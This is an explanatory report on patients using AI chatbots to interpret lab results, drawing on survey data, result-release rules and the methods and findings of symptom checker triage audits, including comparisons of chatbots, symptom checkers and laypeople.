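# What symptom checker audits teach about chatbots that interpret lab results for patients

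## How patients come to read lab results with a chatbot

Patients in the United States can often read their lab results online before a clinician has commented on them, and many ask a chatbot what the results mean and how soon to act. In this report, "chatbot" means a conversational product built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. There is still little evidence on how well these products serve ordinary patients, and it goes out of date quickly.

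Symptom checkers are older than chatbots that interpret lab results and have been studied for longer. These websites and apps ask fixed questions about symptoms and return possible diagnoses, advice on urgency, or both. Researchers have audited them since 2015 by entering written cases and scoring the answers. Others have studied whether symptom checkers make people more anxious or change how often they seek care. A patient reading a lab report with a chatbot is in much the same position as someone using a symptom checker. Both are trying to decide, with only software to help, whether something is wrong and whether it can wait.

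### One patient's blood test

KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* describes one such patient. Judith Miller, a 76-year-old in Milwaukee, had routine blood work in July 2025. The same day, her phone alerted her that the results were in her patient portal, the website or app where patients see their medical records and test results. Her doctor messaged the next day that the tests were fine overall. But the report listed high carbon dioxide and a low anion gap, and Miller wrote back to ask about them. While she waited for a reply, she put the results into Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

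The mark that had caught her eye is called a flag. Beside each value, the lab prints a reference range, which covers the middle 95% of results in a healthy comparison group. The report flags any value outside that range, usually with a letter or a colour, so about one in twenty healthy results gets a flag. A flag is not a diagnosis and gives no advice on urgency.

Miller's two flagged results may have had a single cause. The carbon dioxide figure on a standard blood panel mostly reflects bicarbonate, and the usual formula for the anion gap subtracts chloride and bicarbonate from sodium. If bicarbonate rises while sodium and chloride don't change, the gap falls by the same amount. A clinician would probably spot this, but a patient sees two separate problems.

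Miller said that Claude gave her a clear understanding of the abnormalities, and because the answer contained nothing alarming, she was not anxious while she waited. After four weeks and a couple of follow-up messages, her doctor ordered repeat blood work and an extra test that Miller had suggested. The results were normal. KFF Health News does not give the version of Claude, and the normal results do not show that its explanation was right, since they could also have followed a reassuring but mistaken one. The case is more useful for showing a gap in her care. Her doctor commented quickly, but Miller waited a month for an answer about the two flagged values. Many patients start with only a flag and no message.

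### Why the result arrives first

Since April 5, 2021, federal regulations under the 21st Century Cures Act have prohibited "information blocking", which means practices that interfere with access to electronic health information. According to the federal health IT office's FAQ *Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results*, providers need not post results unprompted but must respond promptly once a patient asks for them. News reports tend to overstate this duty as an order to publish every result at once. In practice, a patient who asks may see a result at the same time as the clinician who ordered it. The office also regards a blanket policy of holding lab results until a clinician has reviewed them as probable interference. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine and colleagues, 2026) describes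 how many organisations responded by making immediate release to the portal their default.

Providers may delay releasing a result if the patient asks, although Richwine and colleagues observe that most portal software does not routinely offer a setting for this. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Information blocking rules update*, Kentucky since 2022 and Texas since September 2025 require a delay of about three days for results such as pathology reports likely to show cancer and tests that could reveal genetic markers. Both legislatures acted after physicians testified about patients who learned they had cancer from a phone notification. These laws largely exclude routine blood chemistry like Miller's. The federal rules may also change. In December 2025, the US health department proposed a revision that it presented as strengthening patients' protection from information blocking (HHS,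 2025).

In England, results held by a general practice ordinarily appear in the NHS App only after the practice has reviewed and filed them, so a clinician has seen them before the patient does. American patients seem to prefer faster access. KFF Health News cites a 2023 study in which 96% of the patients surveyed wanted their results immediately, even if their provider had not yet reviewed them.

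Most patients who are offered online access to their records look at test results before hearing from their provider. *Patient Viewing and Comprehension of Immediately Released Test Results* (Bather, Pagán, Lindenfeld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that 68.6% had done so, based on a national health survey that the National Cancer Institute ran in 2024. The figure covers 4,982 respondents who had had a medical test in the past year and whose providers had offered them online access, so it is not a share of all adults. Richwine and colleagues analysed the same survey with other denominators and got 57.6% of all patients with recent tests and 76% of those who had used a portal in the past year.

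Among those who looked first, Bather and colleagues found that 34.9% rated their understanding of the results, and of what they meant for their care, as "very well", 31.7% as "well", 26.8% as "fairly well" and 6.6% as "poorly". Richwine and colleagues warn that such self-ratings may overstate real understanding. The survey also could not separate normal results from abnormal ones, and it is easy to feel confident about a page of values with no flags. Even so, the ratings compare badly with the 89% who said that their clinicians usually or always explained things clearly in a visit. They also varied with digital literacy. In Richwine and colleagues' analysis, 77% of people in the highest quarter understood their results well, against 53% in the lowest. Only 28% of patients recalled having a choice about whether to see results before their provider could discuss them.

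### How many people ask a chatbot

Independent surveys agree fairly well on how common this has become. West Health (2026), a group of nonprofits, surveyed adults with Gallup in late 2025. KFF (2026), a health research nonprofit, ran a poll in February and March 2026 and a second one in May (KFF, 2026) on how often people turn to AI. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) has the newest figures, from a Pew Research Center survey in June.

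| Survey | Fieldwork | US adults surveyed | What counted as use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Health | Oct–Dec 2025 | over 5,500 | AI for health information or advice | about 25% |
| KFF | Feb–Mar 2026 | 1,343 | AI for health advice in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | 2,480 | AI for health advice at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | 3,488 | Chatbots, ever, for any of eight health reasons | 34% |

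The rows do not form a trend because the questions differ. KFF did ask the same question twice, and monthly use rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026.

Kikuchi and colleagues found that 20% of adults use chatbots to help understand lab results. KFF's spring poll found 19% for a slightly wider category, explanations of tests, lab results or diagnoses. The same poll links this use to the release rules. Of the people who had used AI for health in the past year, 28% said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider, or roughly 9% of all adults. Of the same group, 41%, or 13% of all adults, had entered personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes into a chatbot.

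Chatbots have not displaced older sources of health information. In KFF's poll, 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68% from a search engine. When YouGov asked Americans where they turn first, 24% named a search engine and 8% named AI tools.

Company figures are much larger, but they cover health questions in general. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week, according to CIO Africa's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) gave a daily figure of more than 40 million. By July, the weekly number had passed 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). These are OpenAI's own counts, and they include questions about anything from lab results to building a healthier routine. They show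 that the audience is huge but give little indication of how many people ask about lab results.

### What the products do with a lab report

The simplest way for patients to read lab results with a chatbot is to copy the values into a general one or upload a screenshot of the portal page. One patient of Adam Rodman, a Boston internist interviewed by KFF Health News, did this with ChatGPT to prepare questions for an appointment. Patients use Claude and Gemini the same way, though the companies that make them do not necessarily present them as diagnostic tools. In Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI to decode their medical results*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that Claude is "not designed or marketed for making clinical diagnoses" and that its proper use is to help people prepare for conversations with their doctors.

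OpenAI announced a dedicated product, ChatGPT Health, on January 7, 2026, at first with a waitlist. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) described a feature meant to analyse test results without giving formal diagnoses. On July 23 OpenAI began a wider release, under the name Health in ChatGPT, to US users aged 18 and over on free and paid plans. Users can connect Apple Health, records from supported US hospital systems, the primary care company One Medical, and Function Health, which sells lab testing. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can then compare a new result with earlier ones, which is seldom possible with a pasted report. This helps because a value that has been just outside the range for ten years usually means something different from one that moved there last month. The comparison depends on accurate records, and OpenAI warns that they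 may be incomplete or out of date, for instance by still listing a drug that the patient has stopped taking.

At the July launch, free users got the model GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not train its foundation models on connected records or on conversations that draw on them. But HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not cover consumer health apps, as Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) noted at the first launch.

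The health features also do not activate for every question. In August 2026, Pu, Chang and colleagues (*Challenges of Auditing*, 2026) manually selected Health for 50 patient questions, using GPT-5.3 Instant, and it activated for 42. The other eight were all about someone else's health, so a parent asking about a child's blood count might well get ordinary ChatGPT.

Some hospitals keep a clinician between the AI and the patient. Stanford Health Care, for example, has given its physicians an AI assistant that drafts explanations of lab results for them to send to patients.

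### What carries over from symptom checkers

Auditors of symptom checkers use a few terms that also apply to chatbots. Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where, from self-care to an emergency department. A vignette is a short written patient case used as a test item. Its reference answer, which papers often call the "gold standard", is the diagnosis or urgency level that clinicians agreed is right. Under-triage is advice less urgent than the reference answer, and over-triage is advice more urgent than it.

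Miller's blood work could be written up as a vignette about a 76-year-old woman with no symptoms whose carbon dioxide is above the normal range and whose anion gap is below it. If the clinicians who review the case decide she needs a repeat test within a few weeks, a chatbot that tells her to ignore the results has under-triaged her, and one that sends her to an emergency department that night has over-triaged her.

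A symptom checker leads every user through questions chosen by its designers, with fixed sets of possible answers and outputs. If the designers thought chest pain should prompt a question about breathlessness, everyone with chest pain gets that question. A chatbot takes whatever the patient types and may not ask for what is missing. To measure how much this varies, Pu and colleagues put the same 50 questions to OpenAI's models three times over, through several access routes. In April 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant asked for more information in 54% of runs through the developer interface (API) and 76% in the ChatGPT app. In the health section, tested in August, it did so in 91%. GPT-5.4, also tested in April, asked more often through the API (77%) than in the app (52%). The medical content varied less. When GPT-5.3 answered the same question repeatedly through the same route, any two answers shared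 on average about 65% of the clinical concepts (diagnoses, tests and referrals) that either had added to the question.

The symptom checker is still a useful precedent because the task and its risks are similar. Both products advise people who have no medical training and no clinician at hand on how urgently they need care. Bad advice can delay necessary care or cause needless worry and visits. Outsiders can test either product without access to its code, using cases whose answers clinicians have agreed on beforehand. Researchers had years of experience with this method and its pitfalls before patients began using ChatGPT to interpret blood tests.

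People open a symptom checker because something hurts or worries them, whereas people who ask a chatbot about lab results start from a number, often from a routine test and often without any symptoms. A fair vignette for these chatbots needs a value with its unit and reference range, and preferably the earlier results, the patient's medicines and the reason for the test. The right answer will often be to repeat the test or do nothing, and a scale designed to separate self-care from calling an ambulance is too coarse to grade that well.

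The clinician who ordered a blood test will ordinarily look at the result too, whereas a symptom checker's user may have no clinician involved. This should reduce the harm of under-triage, provided that the patient and clinician eventually talk. In KFF's spring poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

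## How symptom checkers are audited and what the audits found

Most of the evidence on symptom checkers' accuracy comes from vignette audits. These audits expose no patients to bad advice, and other teams can rerun the same cases years later. Most later audits have followed the method used in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015), and several have reused its vignettes.

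### The steps of an audit

Auditors start by choosing cases that differ in urgency. Semigran and colleagues compiled 45 from textbooks and other medical sources, 15 in each of three groups. The emergency cases, such as a blood clot in the lungs, need an ambulance or an immediate trip to an emergency department. In the non-emergency cases, such as a middle-ear infection, seeing a doctor is reasonable but not urgent. The self-care cases, such as a viral cold, will pass with rest or a pharmacy remedy.

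A vignette is usually a few sentences long. One of the 45 describes a 12-year-old girl with sudden, severe abdominal pain, vomiting, diarrhoea and a temperature of 40°C. The diagnosis is appendicitis and the right advice is emergency care. The original text uses clinical language, so auditors often reword it. The appendix to *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, a later paper from the same research group, prints both versions of each case. Where the clinical version mentions "guarding" (abdominal muscles that tense when touched), in the parent's version the girl won't let anyone touch her stomach.

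The group also removed all laboratory and imaging results when it reworded the cases. The original version of a case of acute liver failure gives a liver enzyme level of 6,498 units per litre, more than a hundred times the usual upper limit. In the reworded version, the patient's husband knows only that she is confused and drowsy, has a tender abdomen and has been taking a lot of painkillers. Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, also removed references to clinical tests. Leaving out test results makes sense for a tool that people use before they have had any tests, but scores from such audits therefore concern symptoms alone.

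The next step is to set the reference answers. Two physicians independently rated each of the 2015 cases, then discussed their disagreements, according to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026). Ceney and colleagues relied on guidance from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England. Clinicians can disagree about the right answer, which is one reason the same tool scores differently in different audits.

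Someone then has to enter each vignette into the symptom checker as if they were the patient. The checker will ask about things the vignette does not mention, such as how long the pain has lasted, and the person must either guess or decline to answer. Kopka and Feufel recommend that at least two people enter every case, add nothing that is not in the vignette and choose "not sure" when they lack information. The auditor then uses the advice that came up most often. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that most used only one person to enter the cases.

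For each case, the auditor records the tool's ranked list of possible diagnoses and its advice on urgency. Tools label urgency differently, so the auditor has to match each tool's advice to the levels used in the reference answers. For example, Kopka and Feufel suggest counting "see a doctor within a day" as non-emergency care, then checking whether the results change if it counts as an emergency.

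A chatbot's free text is harder to score. *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, which mostly tested the December 15, 2022 version of ChatGPT, includes the chatbot's answer to a vignette about a woman with worsening asthma. ChatGPT advised emergency care if she had difficulty breathing, and an appointment within 24 to 48 hours if her symptoms were less severe. The scorers marked this correct because the woman was short of breath. A stricter scorer might have objected that the answer left the patient to do the triage herself.

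### How the answers become scores

One vignette entered into one tool counts as one evaluation. The usual measures are simple proportions.

| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| First-listed diagnostic accuracy | evaluations with the correct diagnosis first ÷ evaluations that returned diagnoses |
| Top-n diagnostic accuracy | evaluations with the correct diagnosis among the first n ÷ evaluations that returned diagnoses |
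| Triage accuracy | evaluations with advice at the reference level ÷ evaluations that returned triage advice |
| Under-triage rate | evaluations with advice less urgent than the reference level ÷ evaluations that returned triage advice |
| Over-triage rate | evaluations with advice more urgent than the reference level ÷ evaluations that returned triage advice |

Triage accuracy, the under-triage rate and the over-triage rate add up to 100%. Many papers also report "safety", which often means the share of advice at least as urgent as the reference answer. This share equals 100% minus the under-triage rate.

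An under-triage rate across all cases will look small if few of the cases are urgent, so it also helps to know the share of evaluated emergencies that got less urgent advice. Cases that a tool cannot handle are usually left out of the count, which can make a tool that covers only easy complaints look better than it is. Kopka and Feufel therefore want auditors to report how many of the cases each tool was able to answer.

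Triage accuracy alone is a poor guide to safety. Suppose a tool told everyone to go to the emergency department, regardless of what they typed. On 45 vignettes split equally between the three triage levels, it would be right about the 15 emergencies and wrong about the other 30, so its triage accuracy would be 33%. It would over-triage 67% of cases and under-triage none.

| Advice given to everyone | Triage accuracy | Under-triage rate | Over-triage rate | Emergencies missed |
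| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the emergency department | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| See a doctor this week | 33% | 33% | 33% | 15 of 15 |
| Look after yourself at home | 33% | 67% | 0% | 15 of 15 |

All three tools have the same accuracy, but only one would send a person with a heart attack to hospital. Accuracy weights all errors equally, whether the advice was too urgent or not urgent enough. A low under-triage rate is not enough either, because the tool that never under-triages would also send everyone with a cold to the emergency department.

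The 33% also depends on the mix of cases. *Symptom checkers*, a critical review of the evidence by Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), assumes that about 0.5% of the problems that lead people to use a symptom checker at home are acute and life-threatening. If those were the only true emergencies, the tool that always advises emergency care would be right for about five users in a thousand.

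### The 2015 audit

Semigran and colleagues tested 23 free English-language symptom checkers. Nineteen offered diagnoses and 15 offered triage advice, including 11 that did both. Not every tool could handle every case, so the study had 770 evaluations for diagnosis and 532 for triage.

| Outcome | Share of evaluations | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 34% | 31–37% |
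| Correct diagnosis in the first 20 | 58% | 55–62% |
| Correct triage, all cases | 57% | 52–61% |
| Correct triage, emergency cases | 80% | 75–86% |
| Correct triage, non-emergency cases | 55% | 47–63% |
| Correct triage, self-care cases | 33% | 26–40% |

The tools did best on emergencies and worst on cases where the patient could safely have stayed at home, as one would expect from cautious software. This was partly because four of the tools never advised self-care, as Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues point out, so they could not get any of the self-care cases right. The 11 tools that could give such advice answered 46% of these cases correctly. Despite the tools' caution, their advice was not urgent enough in one emergency out of five.

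Accuracy varied widely among the tools, from 33% to 78% for triage and from 5% to 50% for the first-listed diagnosis. iTriage had the lowest triage accuracy because it recommended emergency care in every case, though this also meant it never told anyone with an emergency to stay at home.

In 2016, members of the same group compared the symptom checkers with physicians, using the same vignettes. *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco and colleagues, 2023) reports that 234 physicians took part. Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 72.1% of cases, against 34% for the symptom checkers. They had it among their first three in 84.3%, against 51.2%, according to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019). The gap is large, but clinicians wrote the cases in clinical language, which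 suits physicians. Even so, physicians got more than a quarter of the cases wrong at the first attempt, possibly because a few sentences of text are not enough to settle a diagnosis. The comparison did not cover triage, so it does not show how much better physicians would have been at judging urgency.

### The same cases five years later

Schmieding and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, repeated the audit between June and December 2020 with the same 45 vignettes and reference answers. They found 22 symptom checkers that gave triage advice. The median tool got 55.8% of cases right, compared with 59.1% in 2015.

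The errors changed direction over those five years, even though overall performance appeared not to change. The table covers only tools that could recommend self-care, and its percentages come from Schmieding and colleagues' counts for both years.

| | 2015 (11 tools) | 2020 (17 tools) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage accuracy, all cases | 61% | 59% |
| Emergencies missed | 21% | 43% |
| Non-emergency cases sent to emergency care | 32% | 13% |
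| Self-care cases sent to emergency care | 18% | 3% |
| Self-care cases sent to any clinician | 54% | 54% |

Between 2015 and 2020, the accuracy of symptom checkers barely changed, but the share of emergencies they missed doubled. In 2015 the tools made nearly three over-triage errors for every under-triage error, and by 2020 the two were almost equally common. In most of the emergencies missed in 2020, the tool advised seeing a doctor without urgency; only 3% of emergency evaluations ended in advice to stay at home. Non-urgent care is better than none, but an appointment a week later would be of little use to someone with a clot in the lungs. People with minor complaints were less likely than in 2015 to be sent to an emergency department, but no more likely to be told they could look after themselves.

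Some of this shift reflects a change in which tools were available. Only eight of the 15 triage tools from 2015 were still available, and five of those eight had improved their overall accuracy. Schmieding and colleagues kept obscure apps out of the 2020 sample by excluding those with fewer than 100,000 downloads or a rating below four stars. They consider their greatest limitation to be that one research assistant, who was not a native English speaker, entered all the cases. However, a separate Australian audit by Hill and colleagues in 2020, which used partly different vignettes, also found that tools recognised a smaller share of emergencies than in 2015. The median tool in that audit recognised 61.5% of emergencies, compared with 51.9% in Schmieding and colleagues' own data and 85.7% in 2015.

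Diagnosis did seem to improve. The median tool listed the correct diagnosis first in 45.5% of cases, up from 35.5%, and six of the seven diagnostic tools in both audits improved. But the vignettes and their answers had been public for five years, so developers could have tuned their products on them. In Hill and colleagues' audit, which included some new cases, the median was 34.3%. That audit also tested a different set of tools, so the lower figure does not prove that any developer tuned on the vignettes, but it is a reason to distrust the gain.

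Better diagnosis would not necessarily have led to better triage. When a tool listed the correct diagnosis first, its advice on urgency was still wrong 38% of the time, in both 2015 and 2020. Schmieding and colleagues suggest that developers may have attached the wrong urgency level to some diagnoses. Differences between national health systems could explain some of these errors, but probably not the disagreements about what counts as an emergency. Auditors therefore have to score diagnosis and triage separately. Similarly, a chatbot may correctly explain what a high potassium result means but still be wrong about how soon the patient needs to act.

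### What the wider literature adds

*The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies that together covered 48 symptom checkers. Half of the studies used real patients. Depending on the study, the symptom checkers on average listed the correct diagnosis first in 19% to 37.9% of cases and gave correct triage advice in 48.8% to 90.1%.

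The upper end of that triage range is doubtful. It comes from a 2020 study by Gilbert and colleagues, who tested eight tools on 200 vignettes. Kopka and colleagues' 2025 review lists the average triage accuracy in the same study as 25.9%. For Symptomate, one of the tools, Wallace and colleagues' review lists 97.8% and Kopka and colleagues' lists 11.5%. The higher figures appear to be rates of safe advice, which also count some answers that don't exactly match the reference answer. Exact matches were also harder to achieve because Gilbert and colleagues used six levels of urgency rather than three. Without this study, the highest average in Wallace and colleagues' review is 66.7%, much closer to what Semigran and colleagues found.

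Wallace and colleagues also found that accuracy varied widely with the kind of case. WebMD's symptom checker, which appeared in eight of the ten studies, listed the correct diagnosis first in as few as 3% of cases, among patients with hepatitis C, and as many as 53%, on a set of general vignettes. Two studies found that tools triaged emergencies more accurately than other cases, as in 2015. A study of eye conditions found the reverse, with WebMD correctly triaging 39% of the emergencies and 88% of the other cases. A tool may therefore triage chest pain cautiously but sudden loss of vision much less cautiously.

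Riboli-Sasco and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of general-purpose symptom checkers, 13 of which measured triage. They judged triage accuracy suboptimal in nine of the 13. Nine studies looked at the direction of errors, and five of these found a tendency to over-triage, but under-triage was also common in some places. When researchers in Hong Kong entered the records of emergency department patients, the Drugs.com checker under-triaged 24% of the patients and the FamilyDoctor checker 45%.

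In a Canadian study of 581 patients, Chan and colleagues estimated that following a symptom checker's advice could have cut hospital visits by 55%, but with potential harm from delayed care in 2% to 3% of cases. Ceney and colleagues, by contrast, estimated that all 12 tools they tested would increase demand on services. Both estimates assume that users follow the tool's advice, but none of the 14 studies checked whether they do.

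The quality of this literature is modest. Riboli-Sasco and colleagues rated six of the 14 studies at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and some authors worked for the companies whose products they tested. However, *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) describes good results for one symptom checker, tested on real cases that had been reported to regulators because someone had triaged them wrongly. The tool had an accuracy of 91% and a safety rate of 94%, but these figures are little evidence of what a patient would get from another tool.

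Over-triage is probably a bigger problem in daily use than the vignette scores suggest, because most people who consult a symptom checker at home are not seriously ill. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues illustrate this with tools that recommend professional care in 85% of episodes, a rate found in earlier research. If 1,000 people use such a tool and 200 of them need a clinician, a tool that detects 90% of those correctly refers 180. But it refers 850 people in all, so 670 of the 800 who could have stayed at home are also told to seek care. Only the other 130, or 16%, are correctly told that they don't need it. The 20% prevalence is an assumption, but even if 50% of users needed care and the tool detected all of them, only 30% of the rest would be told they could stay at home.

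### Symptom checkers, chatbots and laypeople on the same cases

A symptom checker that is right 57% of the time may still be useful if people do worse without it. Schmieding and colleagues could test this because 91 laypeople had already rated the same 45 vignettes in an earlier study. Four of the 22 tools beat the median layperson at judging whether a case was an emergency, both in overall accuracy and in recognising emergencies and ruling them out. Five tools beat the median layperson at judging whether the patient needed professional care at all, but no tool did so on both questions.

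Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) added chatbots to the comparison in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*. They took 45 new cases from June 2023 posts on a Reddit forum in which people asked physicians about their symptoms, and changed little beyond typing errors and units. Two physicians set the reference answers. The researchers then collected ratings from 198 American laypeople, entered the cases into 12 symptom checkers, and on November 28 and 29, 2023, gave them to five chatbots: ChatGPT with GPT-4, Google Bard with PaLM 2, Claude 2, Llama 2 and Pi.

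| Share of cases triaged correctly | Laypeople | Symptom checkers | Chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 62.4% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Emergency | 78.6% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Non-emergency | 73.2% | 76.4% | 95.3% |
| Self-care | 34.6% | 46.8% | 6.2% |

The chatbots and the symptom checkers were about equally accurate overall, and laypeople were slightly less accurate. The scoring gave the symptom checkers some advantage, because two students entered each case and the researchers counted it as correct if either student got the right advice.

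A tool that told everyone to see a doctor this week would have scored within a point of the chatbots' average. Judging by the percentages, the set contained 30 non-emergency cases, 13 self-care cases and only two emergencies, so that tool would have got 30 out of 45 right, or 66.7%. The chatbots did roughly the same thing, since they almost never told anyone to stay at home and recognised only half of the emergencies. The emergency figure is based on just ten answers, from five chatbots on two cases, so it shows very little about how safe even those models were. The finding that they almost never advised self-care is better supported, since it held across 65 answers.

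Kopka and colleagues' 2025 review found the same pattern in a slightly larger set of studies, which included this one. Average accuracy on self-care cases was 10.8% for chatbots, 35.6% for laypeople and 42.1% for symptom checkers. The averages were closer on emergencies, at 66.7% for chatbots, 67.9% for laypeople and 74.5% for symptom checkers. Overall accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 76.0% among individual chatbots and from 11.5% to 90.0% among individual symptom checkers, so the choice of product mattered far more among symptom checkers. All these chatbot results come from models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

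*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025), a small audit of newer models, tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and NHS 111 online, the symptom checker of England's health service, on ten cases between September 20 and 25, 2025. Five of the ten cases needed an emergency department. Each product got nine right. NHS 111 online wrongly offered a nurse's call to a patient with acute glaucoma, who should have gone to hospital at once. Both chatbots sent a patient with a kidney infection to the emergency department when a general practice could have treated the infection.

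A score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Brown also wrote the cases, set the reference answers and ran each case only once. The scale had just two levels, so a chatbot that sent someone with a cold to a general practitioner would have lost no marks. The test therefore could not detect the older models' main weakness, which was that they too rarely recommended self-care.

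The three products differed in how they reached their answers. NHS 111 flagged three of the emergencies on its opening page and asked between eight and 22 questions about the other cases. ChatGPT asked one follow-up question in the whole test, about a sprained ankle, and Gemini asked none. The two chatbots could answer with so few questions because Brown's vignettes already contained the details that mattered.

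## Why the same symptom checker scores differently in different audits

When Schmieding and colleagues reran the 2015 vignettes in 2020, the symptom checker Ada put the correct diagnosis first in 53% of cases. A year earlier, it had done so for 30% of patients in an American emergency department. Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022) report both figures in *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*. The software may have changed a little in that year, but the two tests differed much more than the two versions of Ada did. An audit score depends on both the tool and the auditor's decisions about which cases to use, who writes them, who sets the reference answers, who types the cases in, and how to count cases the tool cannot handle.

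### The mix of cases

In the 2015 audit, triage accuracy was 80% for emergencies, 55% for non-emergency cases and 33% for self-care cases. With equal numbers of each, the total is the average of the three, 56%. The published total was 57% because some tools did not answer every case. For any other mix, the total is the average weighted by each level's share of the cases.

Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assume that 20% of home users need a clinician, including 0.5% who have an emergency. With that mix, the total is 0.005 × 80 + 0.195 × 55 + 0.80 × 33, or about 38%. The last row of the table uses a mix that might suit an emergency department.

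| Mix of cases | Emergency | Non-emergency | Self-care | Accuracy of the 2015 tools | Accuracy of telling everyone to stay at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal thirds | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 56% | 33% |
| Home use | 0.5% | 19.5% | 80% | 38% | 80% |
| Emergency department | 50% | 40% | 10% | 65% | 10% |

The tools give the same advice in every row, but their score ranges from 38% to 65%. In the home-use mix, a tool that told everyone to stay at home would score more than twice as high as the real ones while missing every emergency. If an audit reports accuracy at each urgency level, readers can recalculate the overall score for the users they have in mind. They may need to, because the mix of urgency levels varies among real users too. Fraser and colleagues cite a California health system where clinicians considered 29% of symptom checker assessments to be high urgency.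 Similarly, the overall score of a chatbot that interprets lab results will depend on how many of the test reports contain only mild, harmless flags.

A realistic mix of cases can also raise a score. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested a symptom checker from Babylon, the British company where most of the researchers worked, on 100 vignettes. The tool's list of possible conditions included the right one in 80.0% of cases. Weighting each vignette by how common its condition is raised that figure to 97.9%. The same weighting lowered the score of one of the study's seven doctors from 80.9% to 52.0%, largely because that doctor had missed one very common condition. With realistic weights, a few vignettes can decide the total, so an audit needs many cases of common complaints before a weighted score is informative.

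### Who writes the cases

Clinicians usually write a vignette by starting with a disease and working out what symptoms the patient would have. Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022), in *Online Symptom Checkers*, warn that this can produce textbook cases that aren't worded the way a patient would describe them. The symptoms of a rare disease also often fit a more common one just as well, so a tool that sensibly lists the common disease first is marked wrong.

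The choice of author also affects which diseases appear. Independent practitioners wrote the 100 Babylon vignettes, but each one had to describe a condition that the software covered. The vignettes left out skin conditions, pregnancy and children's illnesses, so the test could not show how the software would respond to a user with a rash.

Some researchers start from real events instead, as Kopka and colleagues did with Reddit posts in their 2024 study. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* kept its vignettes close to the official reports on each case, partly to avoid wording them to suit the app.

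### Who sets the reference answers

Razzaki and colleagues' study shows how much a symptom checker's score depends on who judges it. An outside physician set a range of acceptable urgency for each vignette. Advice counted as safe if it was at least as urgent as the bottom of that range, and as appropriate if it fell within the range. Three of Babylon's GPs then set their own ranges for the same vignettes.

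| Who set the range | Babylon: safe | Doctors: safe | Babylon: appropriate | Doctors: appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside judge | 97.0% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| GP 1 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 74.0% | 83.5% |
| GP 2 | 81.0% | 75.3% | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| GP 3 | 90.0% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

All four judges rated the same advice from Babylon. Its safety score was higher than the doctors' average with every judge, but only slightly higher with GP 1. Its appropriateness score ranged from 9.5 points below the doctors' average to 3.5 points above it, depending on the judge.

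El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking*, with funding from the symptom checker company Healthily. GPs affiliated with Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners wrote 139 vignettes and gave each one three possible diagnoses and a triage level. Three other GPs read the vignettes without seeing those answers and supplied their own, and the researchers merged the two sets. Six people without medical training each entered all the vignettes into Healthily's symptom checker, and the published scores cover 556 of the resulting 834 simulations. Healthily's triage matched the original answers 43.3% of the time and the merged answers 61.9% of the time.

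The second opinions do not explain all of that rise. The College's GPs chose the triage level for the most likely diagnosis, while the merged set based it on the most serious diagnosis listed. For a patient who probably has indigestion but might be having a heart attack, the first rule could lead to self-care and the second leads to urgent care. The way simulations were counted seems to have changed too. The paper lists 127 simulations as having no triage advice when scored against the original answers, but only 14 when scored against the merged ones, even though the choice of answers cannot change the tool's advice. Without those simulations, accuracy rises from 56% to 63%, a gain of about seven points instead of nearly 19.

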